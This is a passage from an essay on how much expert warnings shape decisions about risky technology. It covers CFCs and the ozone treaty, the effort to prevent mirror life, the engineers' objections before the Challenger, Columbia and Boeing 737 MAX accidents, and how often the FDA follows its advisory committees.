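Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

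Molina and Rowland couldn't limit CFCs by stopping their own research, because chemical companies made the gases and millions of people used them, so they needed governments to act. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The European Community had access to the same published science, but in 1980 it only capped production capacity and called for a 30% cut in CFC use in spray cans.

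Comparing countries like this is one of the methods Haas recommends, but here the result is ambiguous. Scientists and officials who accepted the hypothesis held posts in the US Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and the State Department, while Europe had fewer such people in similar posts. British and French officials also worked closely with their countries' CFC producers. Either difference could explain why Europe did less.

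In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a general treaty on protecting the ozone layer, but could not agree on binding limits for CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. An assessment organised by NASA and several international bodies then gave governments a common account of the science. The UN Environment Programme, led by the scientist Mostafa Tolba, ran the negotiations on limits. The US interior secretary opposed strong controls, but President Reagan approved a tough negotiating position. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out.

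Haas presents ozone as a case in which experts helped bring about the outcome they preferred by framing the issue and identifying specific policies. The rival explanation is that DuPont, a chemical company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came to see a ban as good business. CFCs provided only about 2% of its revenue, and anyone could make them. Substitutes would be harder to make and could sell for several times as much. American producers had also lost much of the spray-can market and might face more American rules, so they preferred a treaty that would bind their European competitors too. In September 1986, a year before the treaty was signed, DuPont announced that it would support international limits.

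DuPont's interests help explain why the treaty met so little American resistance, but not why anyone proposed it. Customers had no reason to pay several times as much for a substitute unless governments restricted CFCs, and governments restricted them because of the chemists. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation began to look unlikely. The company's later behaviour also suggests that evidence mattered. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the science didn't justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a NASA-led panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

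Experts almost certainly had a large effect on whether governments limited CFCs at all, because nobody can see or feel the ozone layer thinning. Their effect on how deep the 1987 cuts were is much less clear, since commercial interests were pushing in the same direction by then. Molina and Rowland were probably replaceable as individuals, because other chemists were already studying how chlorine affects ozone and might have linked CFCs to ozone loss within a few years.

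### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things overwhelmingly use only one. A mirror bacterium, which does not yet exist, would be built from the opposite forms. WHO (2026) explains that such bacteria might evade immune systems and natural predators, and so cause deadly infections and irreversible ecological damage.

Scientists published a warning about mirror life as early as 1992, but funders still supported the idea. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders supported related work.

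The more recent effort, on mirror life, began at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking charity. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone on its biosecurity team suggested looking into the risk. In 2019 the organisation began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biosecurity questions, including mirror life.

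In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, say the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that some members had spent years working towards the technology. The group thought somebody could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, the group wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with engineered safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous.

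Ireland reports that funders and researchers have scaled back or abandoned the earlier projects, and that the scientists who wrote the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. The effect is clearest on the people who gave up their own goal. It is harder to say how many others would have tried, since the work was so far from succeeding.

Several American funders have confirmed that they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or have told synthetic biologists to avoid enabling it. Britain's main public research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse. In 2025, an international biotechnology meeting named after Asilomar produced a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it to be safe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. But in February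 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said he was disappointed that no major scientific body had put one in place.

Official bodies have mostly published explanations and called for more discussion. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, proposes a global forum to define "red lines". In the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the British government makes a vague commitment to work with experts on longer-term concepts such as mirror biology, to gain the benefits of new technology and reduce the risks. American and Chinese experts from outside government went further after a meeting in Beijing in November 2025. In a joint statement published by the NTI, an American security organisation, they called for national and international frameworks and said that mirror life should never be created.

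*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford et al., July 2026) still urged the United States to commit clearly to not developing mirror life and to start on legislation and treaties, because these take a long time.

These endorsements are less independent than they look. Scientists who wrote the warning now organise meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The US National Academies held a workshop on the subject at the fund's request, and the fund's entry in GCBR Organization Updates (2026) lists the UN, WHO, British and joint US–Chinese documents among its "milestones". If the fund's work led to these statements, it is influential, but the statements are then not separate confirmation that the danger is real.

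Some scientists doubt that it is. The chemist David Perrin said in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that the evidence for immune evasion isn't strong and that several common antibiotics should still work. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, thinks a broad moratorium on early research is premature, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Fady's centre is offering grants for experiments that could settle some of these questions without bringing anyone closer to making a mirror organism.

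Many specialists who didn't write the warning are undecided. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a poll of people at a biosafety meeting, in which 36% said they didn't know how risky it would be to create mirror life and 34% said it would be very or extremely risky. Nobody said it would be safe. Asked whether to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating it, 27% were in favour, 31% were against and 42% were unsure. But 80% thought governments should already be considering rules. The warning's authors may be an epistemic community in Haas's sense, but the people polled aren't one yet, because they agree that there is a problem but have no common policy.

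The harder dispute is about which earlier steps to forbid. Mirror-image molecules can't reproduce, and they may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of a later warning, told BBC Science Focus that the molecules are "very useful and not very dangerous" while mirror bacteria are the opposite, and that the line should be drawn well before the final step. Oehm co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, so a line between molecules and organisms would suit him, but it also seems to be the right place to start. Some more complex components fall between the two, and scientists disagree about whether anyone should make them.

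### Why the results differed

| | Gene splicing, 1974 | CFCs, 1987 | Mirror life, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement among experts | On pausing, but not on the danger | Broad on the basic chemistry | Broad against creating it, weak on bans and earlier steps |
| Commercial stakes | Almost none yet | Large, but the biggest producer could sell substitutes | None in the organisms, some in the molecules |
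| Who had to stop | A few laboratories | A small number of companies, then their customers | Any laboratory that becomes able to do it |
| Cost of stopping | Months of delay | Billions of dollars, spread over years | Very low today |

Agreement about the danger doesn't explain much of the restraint in these cases. The biologists at Asilomar disagreed about the risk and still kept to a pause. The ozone scientists agreed on the basic chemistry for years while Europe did little. This counts against a simple version of Cross's hypothesis, although three cases can't refute it. How easy it is to stop seems to matter more. The pause delayed biologists by a few months, and the ozone treaty came together once the largest producer expected to stay in business under it.

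If that is right, researchers have the most influence on mirror life now, while nobody makes money from it and few careers depend on it. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, who co-wrote the warning, said he could imagine a future drug company promising to build mirror life and keep it safely contained. Scientists would find it much harder to object to a company with investors and a promising drug than to a grant proposal. But evidence is thin at this early stage, so a government can easily pick whichever experts it prefers, as it can when AI researchers disagree.

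The number of actors matters more for mirror life than it did for ozone. A country that cheated on the Montreal Protocol did limited damage, and the other countries' cuts still helped. But one laboratory that made a mirror bacterium might undo everyone else's restraint. If 50 laboratories each independently had a 1% chance of trying and succeeding, the chance that at least one did would be about 39%.

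Social pressure among scientists doesn't always stop everyone. An international summit declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to use edited human embryos to start pregnancies until researchers had resolved the safety questions. Three years later the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. Kalra and colleagues warn that some people may pursue mirror life because they reject the scientific concerns or think they can control the risk, and that there may be few reliable signs before somebody succeeds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, in the hope that these will lead to stronger government action. Voluntary promises were enough for a seven-month pause among a few laboratories, but mirror life would require a pause with no end date.

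## Engineers overruled before accidents: what the inquiries found

The biologists who paused gene splicing could stop the work because they were doing it themselves, but engineers who doubt that a machine is safe usually work for an organisation whose managers decide whether to use it. Most disputes between engineers and managers leave little record, but official inquiries into major accidents can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath. American inquiries into the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes traced in unusual detail what happened to the engineers' warnings.

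### Challenger, 1986

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the joint's rubber O-rings failed to seal. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs the argument hour by hour.

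Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The O-rings had been at 53°F on the coldest earlier flight, and hot gas had blown past some of them. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with it to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. Thiokol's engineers presented their charts in an evening teleconference. Their vice president, Robert Lund, then recommended not launching until the O-rings were at least 53°F.

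Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, disliked Thiokol's recommendation against launching. George Hardy said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's recommendation, which gave Thiokol something close to a veto. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April. Thiokol's booster manager, Joe Kilminster, at first sided with the engineers, then asked for five minutes to confer in private.

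The break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that they weren't getting through. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. When the teleconference resumed, Kilminster read out their reasons and a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke, so Hardy, who was listening from Alabama, had no sign that the engineers still objected. Boisjoly later testified that he had had his say and that managers had the right to decide.

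The officials in charge of the launch never heard about the dispute. Mulloy phoned the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, around midnight to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings because he considered the matter settled at his own level. The launch director told the commission that he wouldn't have launched below 53°F if he had known.

That is easy to say after an accident, and another warning that morning gives some reason to doubt it. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told Aldrich directly that it couldn't assure him it was safe to fly with so much ice on the launch pad. Aldrich went ahead after NASA engineers calculated that the ice wouldn't hit the orbiter. The ice didn't cause the accident, and the commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous.

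### Having to prove that it would fail

Before a normal launch, Thiokol had to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready. Lund testified that before the Challenger launch "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he didn't notice the change until days later. He looked for proof that the joint would fail, found none and dropped his objection to the launch. He may have done so to please the customer, or he may have honestly considered whether the joint was sure to fail when he should have asked whether it was safe.

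Statisticians who later analysed the flight record estimated that the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. If the risk was anything like 13%, nobody could have proved either that the launch was safe or that it would fail, so the decision depended on who had to supply the proof.

The engineers' evidence also looked weak. They relied heavily on the 53°F flight, and someone pointed out that gas had also blown past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left far more soot, and that it was much blacker, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't.

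The managers had compared only the flights with damage, which were spread across the range of temperatures. Adding the undamaged flights changes the picture. According to the Rogers Commission, O-rings suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

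C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626,

or about 1 in 300. (This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission could choose the dividing line after seeing the data.)

Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* that one good graph of damage against temperature would have stopped the launch, and he blamed the engineers for not drawing it. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (1996) that the engineers didn't have the temperatures for most of the flights, although they had tried to get them. Boisjoly was defending himself, but the reply seems fair about that evening. It doesn't excuse the two organisations, which had a year after the 53°F flight to put the figures together.

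### Schedule pressure or normalisation of deviance

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its recommendation to accommodate a major customer, NASA. NASA had promised Congress that the shuttle would fly often and earn money by launching satellites. In the usual account, managers under this pressure knowingly gambled and broke rules about reporting safety concerns to their superiors.

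The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the launch as a case of misconduct but changed her mind after reading NASA's archived documents. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she concludes that the launch was a mistake made by people following the rules. She calls the process behind it the normalisation of deviance. When a booster came back with damaged O-rings, engineers first treated the damage as a sign of danger, then analysed it and decided it was an acceptable risk. The next successful flight turned that decision into a precedent.

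The designers had expected no erosion of the O-rings. By 1984 managers accepted some, because they calculated that it couldn't exceed 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches cut out of it had sealed in a test. In 1985 a ring in a different joint eroded by 0.171 inches. Marshall blamed the way it checked that joint for leaks and changed the check, and flights continued. It also imposed a "launch constraint", which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette". Vaughan replies that a waiver at NASA was a formal document that followed an extra review, and that engineers applied the phrase "acceptable risk" to parts all over the shuttle.

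She also found that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had produced the analyses that justified earlier launches. This put them in a difficult position the evening before the launch. One of Boisjoly's main charts came unchanged from an earlier presentation, and by his own account it also gave the reasons for continuing to fly.

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan argues that schedule pressure did play a role, but less consciously, by making delay seem unreasonable to both engineers and managers. A Marshall manager told her that he had spent more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints because losing a booster at sea was expensive, unlike eroding an O-ring.

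Vaughan explains the years before the launch better than the commission does, but she probably overstates how much everyone agreed. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, had come to believe that the company should ship no more boosters until it fixed the joint. He said so to his colleagues but, as he put it, "not to the right people". The claim that managers broke no rules is also doubtful, because the commission cites a NASA requirement to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, which nobody did. Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that Vaughan's account makes the launch look inevitable. It clearly wasn't, since Thiokol's first answer was no and Hardy had said he would respect it.

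### Columbia, 2003

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam about two feet long broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to NASA (2011). The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* describes how designers considered foam loss dangerous early in the shuttle programme. But shuttles kept losing foam and returning safely, and managers came to see the loss as a maintenance problem.

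Engineers spotted the impact on film the next day and wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but they never got the pictures. Four days into the flight, the engineer Rodney Rocha emailed to ask whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing, and nobody answered, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. He also asked for images through his own engineering managers, who had no authority over the mission. NASA withdrew one informal request to the military, and an official at headquarters turned down an offer of help, The New York Times (2003) reported. Rocha wrote a much angrier email and showed it to colleagues but never sent it to the mission's managers.

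Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, said that no formal request for images ever reached her (Harwood, 2003, *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish*). She had heard that someone wanted them, but when she asked around, she couldn't find anyone with an official requirement. NASA's head told the Senate that the military would have helped if NASA had called the matter urgent, but that it "had no basis upon which to determine urgency" (SpaceRef). To get the images, the engineers had to show that the damage was serious, which they needed the images to find out.

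The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noticed the same reversal of the burden of proof as in 1986. It also criticised a hierarchy in which managers announced early that foam couldn't do serious harm and junior engineers found it hard to contradict them. It called managers and engineers "clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic". Pictures might not have saved the crew. The board thought NASA could perhaps have sent another shuttle to rescue them, but only if it had discovered the damage early and everything had gone right.

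### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led new software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. The main inquiry into how Boeing and the FAA let this happen is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, but it draws on many internal documents.

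Some of Boeing's technical staff had seen the danger in the 737 MAX's flight-control software. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The software did have this vulnerability, and Boeing left the design unchanged.

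The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. At least four Boeing employees with this role knew about the ten-second test, and none of them told the FAA. These employees had once reported directly to the FAA, but since 2009 they had reported to managers at Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

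Boeing had a financial incentive to play down the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots, and emphasising a new system could have led to more training.

Boeing's engineers, as well as its managers, contributed to the 737 MAX crashes. The House Transportation Committee put "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers" first in its list of causes. Warnings also did not always prevent accidents when they reached someone with the power to act. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later.

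### What recurs, and what inquiries miss

Before the accidents that killed the Challenger and Columbia crews, nobody would act unless engineers showed that something was dangerous. The 737 MAX fits this pattern less well because the law required Boeing to show that the aircraft was safe. However, Boeing's own employees checked much of the evidence.

In all three cases, important warnings did not reach the people who could have acted on them, usually because someone in between thought the question was settled. But Aldrich heard about the ice and the FAA had its own crash estimate, so access to someone with a veto improves an objector's chances but does not guarantee success.

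The organisations making the decision stood to lose from a delay, while passengers and astronauts faced most of the danger. The commission thought NASA should at least have told Challenger's crew about the ice. But staying silent wasn't always in a company's commercial interest. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol that it might lose its contract if it didn't fix the joint.

The inquiries can't show how much any of these features raises the risk of an accident, because governments hold inquiries after disasters and rarely study objections that succeeded. The same features were probably present before many flights that went well. If Thiokol had stood by its first recommendation, NASA would have launched on a warmer day, probably without an accident. Nobody would have known that the engineers had saved seven lives, and some managers would have remembered them as too cautious. Inquiries also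 leave out engineers who raised false alarms, so warnings look more reliable than they are.

### Independent technical authority

After the Challenger accident, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. The board that investigated the Columbia accident therefore expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, but found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. It recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would control technical requirements and approve any waivers. Headquarters would fund the group, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA adopted a version of this and later divided the role among its engineering, safety and medical staff.

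The new arrangement changed who heard objections. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next shuttle launch because foam might still come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard them out but overruled them, and the shuttle launched successfully in July. The two officials didn't appeal, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. In February 2009 engineers and safety officials objected to launching with fuel valves that might crack, and managers postponed the flight until March, after more testing. This is a rare documented case of a successful objection, although nobody knows whether the valves would have failed.

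The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew. That says little about the reform. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was already

(111/113)²² ≈ 0.68.

NASA had also redesigned the tank and begun inspecting the shuttle in orbit on every flight. Routine inspection may have mattered more than the new authority, because engineers no longer had to show that damage was serious before anyone would look for it.

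In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the aircraft manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and penalises managers who interfere with them. In February 2024, an expert panel reported to the FAA that Boeing had made these employees more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings.

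## How often officials act on expert advice: committee votes and field experiments

Decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can show how often an agency follows technical advice in ordinary times, which accident inquiries can't. The FDA decides whether companies may sell new drugs, and before difficult decisions it sometimes consults an advisory committee of outside doctors and scientists, plus a few people who represent patients, consumers and industry. The committee usually meets in public and votes, so anyone can check later whether the FDA followed its advice.

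### Votes and decisions

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They could compare a vote with a later decision in 298 cases, and the two matched in 262 (88%). Most of these votes concerned approval of a new drug. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, but had refused only 67% of those that committees opposed.

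A third of the drugs that committees voted against still reached the market, but this count overstates how often the FDA overruled its advisers. The median time from vote to approval was more than 700 days for these drugs, compared with 74 days for drugs that won their vote. In two years a company can finish another trial, which some committees had asked for. For example, advisers voted to defer a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until a trial ended, and the FDA followed that advice by approving the use once the results were in. But the FDA approved another cancer drug, selinexor, before its trial had reported results, even though the committee had voted 8 to 5 to wait for them.

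An earlier study seems to contradict these results. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA agreed with its advisers 78% of the time. In three quarters of the disagreements, the FDA was stricter than its advisers.

The main reason for the difference is how long each team waited. Zhang and colleagues counted only what the FDA did within a year, so a drug that it approved after 14 months went down as a refusal. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that the FDA had turned down 48 new products against its committees' advice and later approved 29 of them. Daval and colleagues give their figures for new drugs both ways:

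| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved after a yes vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after a no vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 | 5 of 25 |

(The second column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.)

After one year, the FDA was the stricter side in 73% of disagreements, almost the same as in the earlier study. By November 2022, that share had fallen to 20%. It fell, without the FDA becoming bolder, because companies can keep seeking approval for drugs the FDA turns down, while approvals are rarely reversed.

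Even the one-year figures don't show that the FDA is more cautious than its advisers about a typical drug. The FDA departed from 15% of yes votes and 12% of no votes, and it had more yes votes to depart from because committees voted yes more than twice as often as no.

The two studies also covered different products, since Zhang and colleagues included medical devices. Their most worrying result concerns 27 meetings where committees considered new warnings, restrictions or withdrawals for products already on sale. The FDA departed from the advice in 13 cases, and in 12 of those it failed to take the recommended step within a year. Daval and colleagues, who waited longer, found that the FDA's actions matched 23 of 26 safety votes. The FDA may therefore delay restricting a drug more often than it refuses to, but patients keep taking the drug in the meantime. Experts who want to restrict a technology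 already in use are in a similar position to these committees.

### Why agreement isn't influence

Some agreement would happen by chance. In the long-run figures for new drugs, committees supported 71% and the FDA approved 78%. If the votes and the decisions had nothing to do with each other, they would still match in

0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22 ≈ 62%

of cases. So 88% is well above chance, but less impressive than it sounds.

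The drugs that won their votes presumably had better evidence behind them, and the FDA's staff had read that evidence too, so the gap between 97% approval after a yes vote and 33% after a no vote can't be treated as Dahl's measure of power. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the FDA, that they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or that the FDA may organise the committee to get the answer it wants.

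The FDA also differs from the uninformed superior who gives an adviser real authority, because its own specialists study each application. They present their analysis at the meeting, so the staff may also influence the committee.

Close votes would be a better test. A drug that wins by 8 to 7 is probably about as good as one that loses by 7 to 8, so if the FDA approved far more of the narrow winners, that would suggest the vote itself matters. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departed from the advice more often when the committee was divided. This might mean that the FDA gives less weight to narrow majorities, or only that people at the FDA also disagree about the drugs that divide committees. In Daval and colleagues' data, the FDA approved four of the five drugs with tied votes, but five cases are too few to support much of a conclusion.

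The FDA's power to choose which products go to a committee makes the agreement rate even harder to interpret. Suppose an agency decides on 100 drugs, and outside experts would disagree with it about 20 of them. If it consulted a committee about every drug, the agreement rate would be 80%. If it foresaw 15 of the disagreements and skipped those meetings, 80 of the remaining 85 votes would match its decisions, and the rate would rise to 94% even though the experts had no more influence. Selection can also lower the rate, if the agency asks for advice only when it is unsure and leaves out the easy cases.

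The FDA has increasingly approved drugs without consulting its advisory committees ("adcomms"). *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased over the last decade* (Craven, 2022) reports that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. In 2021 the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's covid vaccine for the general population. A few months later the FDA authorised it without asking the committee again, which a study of votes and decisions can easily miss.

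Officials can also choose who votes. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found that half the voters at 88 meetings were temporary members, who join for a particular meeting. The FDA's decision matched the majority of the temporary members 88% of the time and the majority of the permanent members 81% of the time. The gap is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, it could be because officials pick temporary members for their views, or because temporary members know more about the disease.

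A vote that the FDA ignores can still affect another agency's decision. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it. Three of them resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and its maker, Biogen, discontinued it in 2024. Medicare had its own reasons to doubt the evidence, but the advisers' public objections probably made its refusal easier to defend.

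### Frances Kelsey's veto

An FDA reviewer can have much more power than an adviser. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, had worked at the agency for about a month when the Merrell company applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Kelsey thought the safety evidence was poor and told Merrell that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. She kept doing this for more than a year while Merrell complained to her superiors.

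In early 1961 Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing Merrell's application to sell thalidomide for the FDA, read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug. She asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe during pregnancy. That November a German doctor linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given doctors samples for supposed trials. Canada had about a tenth as many people, but its regulators had let companies sell the drug, and thalidomide harmed more than 100 children there. The Canadian decision suggests that another FDA reviewer could easily have approved the drug, so Kelsey probably made a large difference.

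Kelsey could block thalidomide in 1960 by finding that Merrell hadn't shown the drug to be safe. She didn't yet know that it caused birth defects, and unlike the engineers at Thiokol, she didn't have to prove that anything would go wrong. An adviser with the same doubts would have had one vote on a committee whose advice the FDA could ignore. But Kelsey's veto depended on her superiors, who could have given the application to someone else but chose to support her.

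If thalidomide had been harmless, Frances Kelsey's objections would have kept a useful sedative from patients for over a year. Her case shows how much a good reviewer can achieve with a veto, but it isn't evidence that reviewers usually use it well.

### Fewer meetings and new members

Advisory committees depend on officials to ask for their advice. Lawrence (2026) reports in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* that the FDA held 14 committee meetings in 2025, down from 38 in 2024. The decline began long before the second Trump administration, with drug committees meeting 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in 2021. Under that administration, however, the decline became much steeper, and officials began to defend it as a policy.

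In September 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said he wanted to stop asking committees to vote on individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that he considered the meetings a great deal of work, and redundant because the FDA had begun to publish its rejection letters. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that a letter explains a decision the agency has already made, while a meeting lets outsiders comment beforehand. Lurie seems right, and rejection letters also don't help the public question an approval.

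Another senior official, speaking anonymously, told reporters that committees were slow and costly, that their members "do not do their homework", and that some might have conflicts of interest. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded Groups* (Millman, 2026) gives the last complaint some support. It describes a study of the members who represent patients and consumers, many of whom have ties to organisations that drug companies fund. Zhang and colleagues found no link between conflicts of interest and whether the FDA followed a committee, but this finding doesn't show whether the conflicts changed anyone's vote.

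Officials' opinions of committees may depend on who is in charge. In 2022, Marty Makary called it "a slap in the face to science" when the FDA skipped its vaccine committee before approving covid boosters for teenagers. He led the agency during the 2025 cutback.

BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the FDA also followed committee votes less often, though with so few meetings a couple of decisions can change the rate a lot. Meetings resumed in 2026 after a nine-month gap. In July, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a committee voted on individual treatments for muscular dystrophy and melanoma, so the FDA has not stuck to Tidmarsh's plan. By September the FDA (2026) was recruiting new members and calling its committees "a cornerstone" of its process.

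More meetings won't give experts more influence if officials pick members who already agree with them. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members, a job that career staff used to handle. In July 2026 a committee considered peptides, a group of unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The panel was to include people who promote them (Perrone 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). It narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides, despite little evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). If the FDA follows that vote, the agreement rate will go up.

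In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Unlike Oppenheimer, who had a hearing before he lost his clearance, the members were dismissed without one. Kennedy said that the committee was plagued by conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines, and that only replacing every member would restore public trust. The dismissed members and several medical associations replied that members already had to declare conflicts and abstain from votes affected by them, and that removing everyone at once discarded years of experience.

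Within weeks Kennedy's new appointees voted against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, and he accepted their advice. He had edited a 2014 book that called for removing thimerosal from vaccines, so his acceptance is no evidence that the committee influenced him. The official panel's recommendation may still have made his decision easier to defend.

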